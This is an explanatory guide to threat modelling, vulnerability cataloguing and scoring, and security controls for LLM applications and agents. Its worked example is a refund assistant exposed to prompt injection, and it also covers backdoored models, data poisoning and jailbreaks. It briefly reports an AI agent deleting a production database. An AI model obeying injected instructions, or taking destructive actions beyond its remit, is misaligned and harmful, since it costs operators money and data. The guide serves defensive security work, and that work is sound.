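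*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) has the best scheme for this case. It classifies each threat by layer, using seven layers that range from the underlying model to governance, and by how the threat develops over time, using four classes. The refund attack would belong to the memory layer and to the class for threats that accumulate across sessions. The survey found no benchmark that tests such attacks, so developers have no standard way to measure whether their defences against them are improving. A good score on existing tests is therefore little reassurance for an agent with a long memory.

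### Choosing between OWASP's two lists

The agentic list overlaps heavily with the LLM list. Supply chain risks appear in both, and a goal hijack is usually a prompt injection described by its effect on the agent. Excessive Agency, which Constantin ties to a model's tools and credentials, covers many of the same risks as ASI02 and ASI03.

Shen and colleagues object that some threats fall under several entries even within the agentic list, which makes it less useful to engineers who need a specific remedy. Their example is the "rug pull", in which a tool behaves well during a security review and its owner changes it afterwards. They were promoting a rival taxonomy, but the objection is sound for anyone who wants to count incidents or automate a response. It matters less to a team using the list as a set of reminders. OWASP has added to the confusion with a second list of ten agentic risks,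 for its AI vulnerability scoring system. Tool misuse comes first in that list, which also includes "Agent Untraceability", an entry missing from the main list.

The 2026 edition of the LLM list includes a rule for choosing between it and the agentic list. Invicti explains that the LLM list is for a model that serves as a component inside an application, while the agentic list is for a model that has become an actor because it can use tools, remember earlier sessions and cause effects in other systems. According to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, OWASP tells teams to use both lists once a model has tools, persistent memory and the right to execute actions.

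The rule is clear for extreme cases but less so for those in between. A shop's AI assistant that can only look up parcels has a tool but keeps no memory and changes nothing, so the LLM list is probably enough. If the assistant can also issue refunds, the agentic list becomes relevant even without memory, because a wrong answer can now cost money. The rule also doesn't settle where to count an incident. EchoLeak counts as prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure under the LLM list, and as a goal hijack under the agentic one, so anyone adding up incidents from both lists has to check for duplicates.

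## How does a team find the threats to its own application?

A team finds the threats to its own application by threat modelling, which means diagramming the system and asking what could go wrong at each point. OWASP's and MITRE's lists cover AI applications in general, so a team cannot learn from them, for example, that its own refund tool pays out any amount the model specifies.

Packt's *Threat modeling for Azure Machine Learning* frames threat modeling as four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether that is enough. In practice, the process has five steps.

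1. Draw a data flow diagram. As Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, describe it, the basic version has four kinds of element: external entities (people and systems outside the team's control), processes, data stores, and the data flows that connect them.
2. Mark the trust boundaries, where data or requests pass between parties that the team trusts to different degrees.
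3. Go through the diagram and list what can go wrong at each element.
4. Rank the threats.
5. Choose a response to each one, such as changing the design, dropping the feature or accepting the risk.

Threat modeling is most useful before teams write the code, because a diagram is easy to change. They then have to repeat it whenever the system gains a tool or a data source.

### STRIDE

STRIDE is the best-known aid for the third step. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised it at Microsoft, in 1999 according to *Cyber Risk Propagation and Optimal Selection of Cybersecurity Controls*. The name combines the initials of six types of threat, each of which violates one security property.

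- Spoofing is pretending to be another person or program, which violates authenticity.
- Tampering is changing data or code without permission, which violates integrity.
- Repudiation is denying an action when nobody can prove it happened, which violates non-repudiation.
- Information disclosure exposes data to people who should not have it, which violates confidentiality.
- Denial of service keeps legitimate users out, which violates availability.
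- Elevation of privilege is doing something without the necessary permission, which violates authorisation.

A chart shows the analyst which types of threat to consider for each kind of element. For a data store, for example, these include information disclosure.

### A worked example

Suppose the kettle shop wants an assistant that answers customer-service email, looks up orders and issues refunds. The data flows are as follows.

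1. Anyone on the internet can send a message to the shop's mailbox.
2. A program joins the message to the system prompt and sends both to a model that the shop rents from an outside provider.
3. The model asks the search tool for an order. The tool queries the order database and adds the result to the model's input.
4. The model may call the refund tool, which instructs the payment company.
5. The model writes a reply, and the mail program sends it.

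Trust clearly changes at the mailbox, the provider and the payment company. A programmer could easily overlook two other boundaries. The order database belongs to the shop, but it contains delivery notes that customers typed at the checkout, so a search can return a stranger's text. The model's requests to the refund tool come from inside the system, but an email may have prompted them. The team should treat both the search results and the refund requests as untrusted.

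The table lists eight threats, each scored from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood. The scores are invented, and a team's own first scores would also be largely guesses.

| Threat | STRIDE type | Impact | Likelihood | Product | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in an email make the assistant issue refunds that nobody is owed | Elevation of privilege | 5 | 4 | 20 | The refund tool checks the order, date and amount itself, and staff approve anything over £50 |
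| The model misreads the returns policy and refunds honest customers by mistake | None | 3 | 5 | 15 | The same checks in the refund tool |
| A stranger writes in a customer's name and claims the refund | Spoofing | 3 | 4 | 12 | The customer confirms the claim after logging in, and money goes only to the original card |
| A sender quotes someone else's order number and receives that person's address | Information disclosure | 4 | 3 | 12 | The search tool takes the customer's identity from the login, never from the model |
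| A buyer types "manager approved full refund" into the delivery notes | Tampering | 3 | 2 | 6 | The search leaves out free text, and approvals have a field that only staff can edit |
| A customer denies having asked for a refund, and the shop has no record of the request | Repudiation | 2 | 3 | 6 | A log of emails, searches and tool calls that the assistant cannot alter |
| Someone sends thousands of messages with huge attachments | Denial of service | 2 | 3 | 6 | Size limits, a daily spending cap and a queue for staff |
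| The provider updates the model, and the new version approves almost every claim | None | 5 | 1 | 5 | The shop fixes the model version, tests each new one, and caps total refunds per day |

The traditional way to rank risks is to multiply impact by likelihood, which puts the model update last. *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, by Microsoft security staff, recommends setting priority by impact alone instead. Likelihood then determines only the form of the response, such as manual review for rare failures and automatic controls for frequent ones. Under this rule, the model update ties for first.

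Their reason is that a one-in-a-million error can occur thousands of times a day in a global service. That argument is weaker for a small shop, which at 300 emails a day would see such an error about once in nine years. But the update would affect every email at once, and an attacker who finds wording that works will use it again, so neither threat behaves like a rare random error. The shop should rank those two by impact and can keep the product for ordinary mistakes.

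Severity scores also don't transfer well between systems. *LLM in the Middle*, a 2025 review of threats to LLM-based systems, gives a higher score to the threat of wasting a model's computing budget in a scenario where the attacker needs no special privileges.

The design changes matter more than the exact ranking of the threats. The checks inside the refund tool address both of the highest-scoring threats, and they work whether an attacker manipulated the model's output or the output was wrong by accident.

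### What STRIDE misses in learned systems

An analyst can classify the top threat in the table under STRIDE, but nothing in its six types would lead the analyst to think of it. A data flow diagram shows an incoming email as data, and only someone who already knows about prompt injection will see that it can also act as a command, so teams often keep OWASP's list or ATLAS beside the diagram. STRIDE has no type for the two threats marked "None", which need no attacker. The diagram also starts with a finished model, so it leaves out the training data and everyone who handled it.

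*STRIDE-AI*, the method presented in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022), fills the last of these gaps. It covers a system from data collection to model maintenance and sorts the assets into data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts. For each asset, the team asks what it is for and how it could fail. The team then matches each failure to a security property, redefined for machine learning, and through that property to a STRIDE threat type.

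Their test case was a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power plants. Devices at the plants sign their readings, so an attacker cannot easily add false readings to the training data. But the energy company labels the readings later on its own platform, and the signatures do not cover the labels. An attacker with access to that platform could relabel genuine readings and train the model to overlook faults. An analyst who looked only at the running system would have had no reason to ask who adds the labels. This much work makes sense for a team that trains or adapts a model, but the kettle shop can skip most of it because it rents its model.

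Microsoft has updated its own guidance for AI. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) told engineers to assume that attackers had compromised both their training data and its supplier. They also compared each attack to a conventional one, so that security staff could judge it without learning data science. For instance, making a classifier give an answer of the attacker's choice corresponds to a remote elevation of privilege and is rated critical. Much of the document consists of questions for a security review, such as how a team would know if someone had poisoned its data. A post on Shostack + Friends, the blog of the threat-modelling specialist Adam Shostack, objected that this makes threat modelling look like an inspection just before launch, and suggested putting the questions in the future tense. A team that asks how it *will* know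 if its data has been poisoned can still build a way to detect it.

The newer guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, focuses on generative AI and agents. Teams start with what they want to protect, including users' trust and the correctness of answers, and decide what the system must never do. They also look for accidents, such as staff relying on a wrong answer, so the shop's mistaken refunds would appear on the list of threats. Of the adaptations, this one best suits a small team with a rented model. Its drawbacks, according to Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, include added complexity, slower responses and the staff time needed for logs and approvals.

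### Privacy, attack trees and agents

LINDDUN applies the same diagram-based approach to privacy. Its seven types of threat are linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and unintervenability (people don't know about or cannot influence the use of their data), and non-compliance. Each type has a tree that breaks it into more specific causes, as *The Right Tool for the Job* (2026) explains.

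Non-repudiation is a goal in STRIDE and a threat in LINDDUN. If the kettle shop logs every message, it can prove what a customer wrote, but the customer can never deny it, and the shop also stores every complaint about a broken kettle or a late birthday present. A team using both methods has to resolve this conflict, perhaps by keeping full logs of refund requests and deleting other messages after a month.

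Liao, Bellemans and colleagues (2026) extended LINDDUN for generative AI in *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI*. Based on a review of the research literature and an analysis of a chatbot for human resources departments, they revised three of the seven threat types and added 100 examples. They then tried the result on a system with several agents, and experts from universities and industry checked it. This shows the extension is usable, but they did not compare how well ordinary engineers work with it and with the original. LINDDUN is worth the effort for any application that handles personal data at scale or sends it to an outside provider.

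An attack tree examines one threat in depth. The attacker's goal goes at the top, and the branches below are alternative ways to reach it, some of which require several conditions to hold together. To get a false refund from the shop, an attacker could steal a customer's login *and* redirect the payment, or could plant instructions in an email *and* rely on a refund tool that acts on the model's request without checking it. Preventing either condition in a branch blocks that branch, and the shop controls its refund tool far better than it controls the model. Trees grow quickly, so they best suit the two or three threats with the worst consequences.

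MAESTRO is a threat modeling framework for AI agents. Huang (2025) published it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* through the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that issues security guidance. Huang argued that older methods don't adequately cover attacks on models or agents that influence each other. MAESTRO divides a system into seven layers, and the examples in the table apply these layers to the refund assistant.

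| Layer | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The rented model has a hidden backdoor |
| 2. Data operations | Delivery notes contain false approvals |
| 3. Agent frameworks | A library that runs the tools ships a malicious update |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | An intruder on the server steals the refund tool's key |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs expose customers' addresses |
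| 6. Security and compliance | A fraud-detection agent learns from poisoned examples to ignore false claims |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | An outside agent poses as a customer |

The team looks for threats in each layer, then for attacks that cross layers. It then ranks the threats, plans defences and monitors the system. In Huang's example of a cross-layer attack, an intruder gets in through the infrastructure and corrupts the agent's stored data, which then poisons the next version of the model.

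The Cloud Security Alliance released *MAESTRO v2* (2026) for open review on 22 June 2026. It has ten layers in three domains, while the original has seven layers, so a team should note which version its threat model follows. Published trials are still small. For example, *Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) applied the original to one prototype network-monitoring agent. For a single assistant with two tools, most of the seven layers add little to a careful data flow diagram. They become useful when a company runs several agents on its own infrastructure and different teams own the parts.

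### How good are the results?

There is little controlled evidence comparing these methods. No study described here randomly assigned teams to different methods on the same AI system and counted the threats they missed.

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues come closest to a comparison. Their system, which resembles the refund assistant, reads customers' emails and attachments at a small company and writes market reports. They applied three methods designed for AI and checked the threats they found against the nine relevant entries in OWASP's 2025 list.

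| Method | Relevant OWASP entries covered | Found prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-as-a-Service framework, based on STRIDE | 3 of 9 | No |
| ADMIn, which starts from attacks on data, models and inputs | 4 of 9 | Yes |
| ThreatFinderAI, a software tool that draws on ATLAS and other sources | 4 of 9 | Yes |

None of the three methods found supply chain risks or Excessive Agency, so a team that relied on any one of them for the refund assistant could have failed to ask how much the assistant may pay out. Seven of the company's developers then rated the methods and preferred ThreatFinderAI, but they had only read a report on the results. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". The exact counts don't mean much, because the study covered a single system and the researchers decided which threats matched which entries, but the gaps shared by all three methods are more convincing.

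Older research on STRIDE also gives little reason to trust unaided analysts. Scandariato and colleagues found the method slow and prone to missing threats, according to Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues.

Several groups now use language models to draft the threat model. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues built one such tool, ThreMoLIA. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) compares ThreMoLIA, running on GPT-5, with Microsoft's conventional STRIDE tool on two practice applications with 70 deliberate vulnerabilities between them. An expert judged which vulnerabilities each tool's threats covered. ThreMoLIA covered 65 (93%) and Microsoft's tool 39 (56%).

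Microsoft's tool missed all ten AI vulnerabilities, which account for 10 of the 26 vulnerabilities by which it trailed ThreMoLIA. ThreMoLIA therefore also did better on conventional flaws. But its best result on the larger application combined two runs that included extra documents. With only the diagram, ThreMoLIA covered 46 of that application's 63 vulnerabilities, against 35 for Microsoft's tool. More seriously, the score doesn't penalize irrelevant threats, so a tool could score 100% by listing every known threat, even though its users would have to read them all.

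*ThreatForest* (2026) uses several AI agents to draft attack trees from an application's code. Across seven fields, it produced an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application, which is a lot for an analyst to read. A panel of language models, with human experts settling disputes, gave the threats, trees and mitigations quality scores of 0.63 to 0.68. Matching the steps to catalogued techniques scored only 0.29, so an analyst should check any technique numbers in such a draft. *GARAGE* (2026), which studied attacks against vehicles, found that a language model was good at proposing first candidates but weak where an attack depended on implementation details. The model covered 15% of the steps in which an attacker runs code.

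Language models did poorly at sorting threats into STRIDE types in two studies. The best of five models in *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) reached 72% accuracy on threats to 5G mobile networks. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight smaller models in 52 configurations on six 5G threats. Extra training on security or telecoms text did not reliably help, and some models gave types that are not in STRIDE. The first study used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the second deliberately used small ones, so neither gives an error rate for the strongest models of late 2026.

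Human experts' threat models are also hard to use as a standard for comparison. *Auspex* (2025) describes a tool for drafting threat models at the bank JPMorgan Chase. The bank's experts had already modelled eight real banking systems, but their methods varied too much for their models to serve as the correct answers.

A team can still judge a draft by whether it helps with the design. In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti suggest that a good description identifies the flaw and a remedy, explains why the threat matters, and fits the system at hand. "The assistant may be vulnerable to prompt injection" meets none of these criteria. A programmer could act on a description such as, "An email can make the refund tool pay £400 for a £30 kettle because the tool accepts any amount the model supplies. The tool should read the price from the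 order."

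## How are AI vulnerabilities catalogued and scored?

A threat model usually stays within the team that wrote it. But when someone finds a flaw in a product that many organisations use, those organisations need a shared name for it, a description of its cause and an estimate of its severity. Ordinary software security has a separate system for each.

- CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly known vulnerability a number, such as CVE-2025-32711. MITRE runs the programme with US government funding.
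- CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), also from MITRE, names types of weakness. SQL injection, for example, is CWE-89.
- CVSS scores severity from 0 to 10. NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds its own scores to many CVE records, so one vulnerability can have two.

The CVE list had 327,000 records by April 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, 2026), and more than 530 organisations are authorised to assign CVE numbers (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). At a forum in July 2026, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable stressed that a CVE number identifies a vulnerability but does not show whether to fix it before others (CVE Program, 2026).

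### The CWE entries for AI

At least four CWE entries deal specifically with AI.

| Entry | Weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | A recognition system fails to detect or withstand inputs that someone has altered to deceive it | A car takes a stop sign with stickers for a speed limit sign |
| CWE-1426 | A product does not adequately check a generative model's output against its own security, privacy or content rules | A shop's website displays a reply that contains malicious code |
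| CWE-1427 | A product builds its prompts in a way that lets the model confuse outsiders' text with the developer's instructions | An assistant obeys an order in a kettle review |
| CWE-1434 | A product runs a generative model with settings that make wrong or unexpected output too frequent | An assistant set to a high level of randomness invents a returns policy |

Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted CWE-1427 in June 2024 (CWE, 2024). The entry lists "prompt injection" as an alternative term, but CWE notes that this term describes the attack, which may also exploit other weaknesses.

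Nobody has a reliable method for neutralizing untrusted input to LLMs, as programmers have for SQL injection, although the official name of CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", implies that one exists. Almost any application that puts strangers' text into a prompt therefore has this weakness to some degree, so the label is little help in telling careful developers from careless ones.

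Many flaws in AI products are also ordinary programming errors. According to Cisco, the CWE team added AI examples to older entries, including those for SQL injection, code injection and path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder). In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) matched OWASP's 2025 list to CWE. They linked prompt injection to five entries and misinformation to none, because it comes from how models generate text and not from a classic coding fault.

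Analysts do not apply the new entries consistently. Microsoft filed EchoLeak, the attack on its Copilot assistant, under CWE-74, a general entry for injection, although CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, already existed. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident centre, lists only 32 vulnerabilities in its copy of the CWE-1427 entry, and a count of prompt injections based on that list would miss EchoLeak.

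### Two scores for EchoLeak

The EchoLeak vulnerability is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft scored it 9.3 under CVSS 3.1, while NVD scored it 7.5. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists the vector for each score, which is the set of metric values CVSS uses to calculate it.

| Metric | What the analyst decides | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where the attacker can work from | Network | Network |
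| Attack complexity | Whether the attack needs special conditions | Low | Low |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None | None |
| User interaction | Whether another person has to do something | None | None |
| Scope | Whether the harm reaches beyond the flawed component to something under separate control | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | How much is lost | High | High |
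| Integrity | How much is lost | Low | None |
| Availability | How much is lost | None | None |

Microsoft and NVD agree on the first four answers, which describe how easy the attack is, and disagree only about scope and integrity.

CVSS gives each answer a fixed weight. With the formulas in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, the ease of attack comes to the same number for both:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

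For the harm, a high loss has a weight of 0.56, a low loss 0.22 and no loss 0. The formula combines them as 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A). NVD's answers give:

combined loss = 1 − 0.44 × 1 × 1 = 0.56

impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

score = 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5

Changed scope brings in a different impact formula and multiplies the total by 1.08. Microsoft's answers give:

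combined loss = 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 × 1 = 0.6568

impact = 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.717

score = 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.292, which CVSS rounds up to 9.3

Changing one answer at a time shows how much each contributes to the gap.

| Scope | Integrity loss | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | 7.5 (NVD) | High |
| Unchanged | Low | 8.2 | High |
| Changed | None | 8.6 | High |
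| Changed | Low | 9.3 (Microsoft) | Critical |

Scope matters more, but it takes both answers to reach "Critical", which starts at 9.0 in NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*.

Either view of scope is defensible. The attacker's text goes into Copilot but exposes emails and files that other services store, which supports Microsoft's answer. But Copilot and those services belong to one Microsoft product, and Copilot reads the files with the employee's own permissions, which supports NVD's. On integrity, NVD's answer better fits the public description, which mentions only disclosure. CVSS 4.0, which FIRST published in 2023, replaces the scope metric with separate ratings for harm to the flawed system and harm to other systems.

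Microsoft and NVD both scored EchoLeak as requiring no user interaction, which is debatable. In the variant Sotiropoulos described, an employee has to ask Copilot for a summary. If that counts as user interaction, Microsoft's score falls to 8.2 and NVD's to 6.5. CVSS 4.0 has an intermediate option, "passive", for users who only do their normal work.

Microsoft's full vector also records that exploit code was unproven and that an official fix existed. These values lower its score from 9.3 to 8.1, but people usually quote 9.3.

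Another common measure is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026 the EPSS estimate for EchoLeak was about 7%, higher than for 94% of vulnerabilities. Microsoft had fixed the flaw more than a year earlier on its own servers, where Copilot runs, so customers had nothing to install. A security team that sorted its work by EPSS would still put EchoLeak near the top of its list.

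### Why AI flaws fit badly

CVSS has no metric for how often an attack succeeds. Suppose a hostile email makes the kettle shop's assistant pay a false refund once in 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 300 emails has a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). An analyst could rate the attack's complexity as high because it usually fails, or low because sending 300 emails is easy. For EchoLeak, changing the complexity from low to high would cut Microsoft's score to 7.5 and NVD's to 5.9. Analysts do vary in how they rate complexity. CIRCL lists a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a service for managing code, with high complexity and a score of 6.4.

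A CVE record also names the affected product and its versions, but thousands of products may share one model. If someone finds wording that reliably manipulates the model, a single CVE ID for the model would be enough to warn all its users. They would learn little from it about severity, because the same wording might empty a database through one application and only produce offensive text in another. Separate IDs for every application would be more accurate, but nobody has the staff to test them all.

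CVE records also have no good way to express a partial fix. Retraining a model may only reduce an attack's success rate, for example from 20% to 2%. Listing the new version as fixed would mislead anyone facing an attacker who can try 300 times, since at least one attempt would probably succeed.

### Is a jailbreak a vulnerability?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation quotes the CVE definition of a vulnerability as a weakness in software or hardware logic that, when exploited, harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. Getting a chatbot to write forbidden text does not obviously harm any of the three.

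OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers for its own products but excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations, which it asks people to report through other channels. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and publishes models, argues that CVE numbers should generally go to applications and frameworks instead of models. It considers a model's tendency to memorise data or misread altered inputs a statistical property that application designers have to allow for. NVIDIA accepts a possible exception for deliberately backdoored models, because the poisoned weights are a distinct object that people can track.

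The case for scoring the severity of jailbreaks is stronger than the case for giving them catalogue numbers. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that because nobody will ever solve jailbreaks completely, organisations need a standard measure of severity to decide which to deal with first. Developers could adopt such a measure without agreeing that a jailbreak is a vulnerability.

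The CVE Program has been cautious about deciding which AI flaws should get CVE numbers. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) record one board member's warning that outside organisations might decide this if the programme did not set limits soon. Its AI working group surveyed people on the question, and the CVE Program (2025) called the results "surprisingly mixed". By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook on when flaws in AI products should get numbers, covering prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record the group's view that most issues arise in the applications of models, not in the models themselves.

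That view is close to NVIDIA's. It works well for the kettle shop's refund tool, which is flawed because it pays whatever the model requests, but less well for an open model with a hidden backdoor, since every application built on that model inherits the backdoor.

Companies also differ on whether to assign CVE numbers to flaws in hosted services, where customers have nothing to install. Microsoft assigned one to EchoLeak, and in 2024 both Microsoft and Google began publishing CVE records for flaws that require no customer action. OpenAI generally does not reserve numbers for problems on its own servers, so a flaw as serious as EchoLeak in one of its hosted products might never appear in the CVE list. This makes the list a poor basis for comparing companies. The same gap affects the incident counts that OWASP used for its 2026 ranking.

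### OWASP's scoring system for AI

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adjusts a CVSS score for the agent in which the flaw occurs. Version 0.5, which OWASP published in 2025, uses this formula:

AIVSS = (CVSS base score + agent score) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier

The agent score is the sum of ten answers, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1, to questions such as how independently the agent acts, which tools it controls, whether it keeps a memory and how predictable it is. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw and lower if they do not.

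Suppose the flaw in the refund tool has a CVSS score of 8.0, the assistant's agent score is 5.0, and thieves are already using the flaw. The result is (8.0 + 5.0) ÷ 2 × 1 = 6.5. (The inputs are invented.)

The final score is lower than the CVSS score, even though the assistant's independence and tools are supposed to make the flaw more dangerous. Averaging lowers the score whenever the agent score is below the CVSS score. A team that used the same thresholds for both scoring systems would treat the refund flaw as less urgent after taking the agent into account.

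The formula can also overrate minor flaws. A flaw with a CVSS score of 3.0 gets 6.0 in an agent that scores 9.0, even if the flaw has nothing to do with the agent's powers. Every flaw in an agent gets the same agent score, so that score cannot help a team rank them. The formula also gives the ten answers equal weight, so keeping a memory counts as much as controlling tools.

The AIVSS questions are more useful than the score because an analyst who answers them has to consider memory and tools, which CVSS does not cover. Anyone who publishes an AIVSS score should also give the AIVSS version and the CVSS score.

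### Databases of AI failures

Several databases record AI failures that may never get a CVE number. Their admission rules differ too much for their totals to be comparable. One of the newer ones, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, is a public dataset from May 2026 that draws on the others.

| Database | What it admits | Who checks entries |
|---|---|---|
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Failures of particular models and systems, including bias and poor performance as well as security flaws | Its own team reviews submissions |
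| AI Incident Database | Events in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did | Editors review reports from the public, mostly news articles |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Incidents and hazards in news coverage | Software finds and sorts most of the articles |
| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation | Volunteers |
| *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* | Real attacks, published vulnerabilities, research demonstrations and red-team findings | A program checks the format, and each entry needs a link to a source |

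The AI Incident Database has more than 1,000 incidents. The OECD's monitor is much larger because it gathers news with a program, which is faster than having editors read it. The monitor has about 10,000 pages for the new dataset's software to collect. Both are much smaller than the CVE list, but that list would not include the Replit agent's deletion of a production database, because no one exploited a vulnerability.

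The new dataset is convenient because it maps its entries to ATLAS, NIST's risk management framework and OWASP's two lists. Its title is misleading, though, because the dataset includes an entry for each type of attack that garak, a tool for testing language models, can try, whether or not anyone has used that attack on a real target. When two sources describe the same event, the software merges them and keeps the higher severity. If one source used Microsoft's rating for EchoLeak and another used NVD's, the merged entry would be rated "Critical" and would not show that the ratings differed.

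The AI Incident Database is the better starting point for research on how often attacks happen because people have read its entries, although its coverage depends on what journalists choose to report. The new dataset's breadth is an advantage when compiling a list of attacks to test against.

### The US clearinghouse

In 2026, the number of flaws AI tools were finding in ordinary software was a more immediate problem for the CVE Program than how to classify flaws in AI. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for its July forum on the subject. Participants described duplicate reports, false alarms and vulnerabilities that a model had invented. Maintainers of free software, who often have little money or staff, had to sort through them.

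President Trump had ordered a partial response on 2 June. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury secretary 30 days, until 2 July, to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The clearinghouse is to confirm that reported vulnerabilities are real, help distribute patches in order of priority, and coordinate scanning so that organisations do not duplicate or obstruct each other's work. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily, whereas EU law requires some manufacturers to report vulnerabilities.

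The clearinghouse could save maintainers much of the work of sorting reports by confirming them centrally, if it has enough staff to keep up. It covers software vulnerabilities in general, and the order sets no rules for numbering or scoring flaws in AI models. It also relies on patches, which work better for a faulty line of code than for a model that still fails on 2% of deceptive inputs.

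## Which security controls do the catalogues prescribe?

A severity score helps a team decide how soon to fix a flaw, but not how to fix it. For that, teams can use catalogues of controls, which describe safeguards precisely enough for an outsider to check.

OWASP would call the main fault in the kettle shop's refund assistant Excessive Agency. "Reduce excessive agency" is sound advice, but the shop and an auditor could disagree about what counts as excessive. A control has to be more specific, such as requiring that the refund tool pay no more than the price in the order record and that a member of staff approve every refund over £50. The auditor can then read the tool's settings, ask staff how they approve refunds, and try to put a £60 refund through a test account. NIST's guide to assessing SP 800-53 controls calls these three methods examine, interview and test.

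Passing these checks would show only that the control works as written. A thief who stayed under the limit could still claim £49 on ten different orders.

### Least privilege, adapted for AI

SP 800-53 has more than a thousand controls and enhancements (additions that strengthen a control), and few systems need all of them. NIST therefore publishes baselines, ready-made selections for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high harm. An overlay adapts the catalogue further for one kind of system. It can add or remove controls, change their wording, fill in blanks that NIST left for each organisation, or add guidance. Overlays already exist for industrial control systems and high-performance computing.

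NIST's January 2026 annotated outline for predictive AI contains the first worked examples for AI. One is AC-06, Least Privilege. The existing control requires organisations to give people, and programs acting for them, only the access they need for their tasks. NIST (2026) adapts it as follows.

| Part of the control | What the outline contains |
|---|---|
| Already in the moderate baseline? | Yes |
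| When it applies | Throughout the system's life |
| Requirement | No change |
| Blanks for the organisation | None filled in |
| Added guidance | Set the minimum access for users, services, models and pipelines. Consider giving training pipelines, running models and monitoring agents their own identities. Restrict each service account to particular datasets, model files and computers. Expect these needs to change over the system's life |
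| Related attacks | Model poisoning (NISTAML.011) and data poisoning (NISTAML.013) |

The advice about separate identities is practical. If one account runs both training and monitoring, an intruder who takes over the monitoring program can also alter the training data. An auditor can check for shared accounts by listing all accounts and their permissions.

But NIST put the advice in the control's discussion, which explains a requirement without adding to it. An auditor who found a shared training account could argue that it violates least privilege, but could not cite a line that forbids it. The outline treats 11 controls this way, adding discussion text to each but no new requirements. It fills in a blank only in RA-05, on vulnerability scanning, where the organisation must scan when it deploys the system, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals it chooses.

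The selection of controls is more useful than the new wording. Six of the 11 are outside the moderate baseline, so an organisation that implemented only the baseline would miss them. The six include threat modelling by developers and measures to stop attackers extracting a model or its training data. NIST lists 48 more candidates, from differential privacy to automatic voltage controls.

Some of the links between controls and attacks are loose. NIST ties a control on detecting denial of service to model extraction (NISTAML.031), which takes many queries. The outline does not list the energy-latency attack (NISTAML.014) there, although that attack exhausts a system's computing power and is a more obvious match. Anyone using these attack numbers to prove that a set of controls covers the taxonomy would need to read the text behind each one.

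### How far NIST's overlays have got

According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), NIST builds each overlay in four steps: it chooses a use case, assesses its risks, selects and adapts controls, and compares the result with the controls an organisation already has. The predictive overlay covers two cases, a program that forecasts machine breakdowns from a company's own sensor data and one that screens job applicants' CVs. The CV screener is more exposed because anyone can send a CV. In January, NIST had not yet done the final comparison for either case.

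NIST plans a series of reports on the project's five use cases: generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers.

| Planned report | Subject | Latest text |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method | Partial outline, January 2026 |
| IR 8605A | Predictive AI | Outline with 11 worked controls, January 2026 |
| IR 8605B | Generative AI | Use case in the August 2025 concept paper |
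| IR 8605C | AI developers | Use case in the concept paper |
| IR 8605D | Single agents and groups of agents | Use cases in the concept paper |

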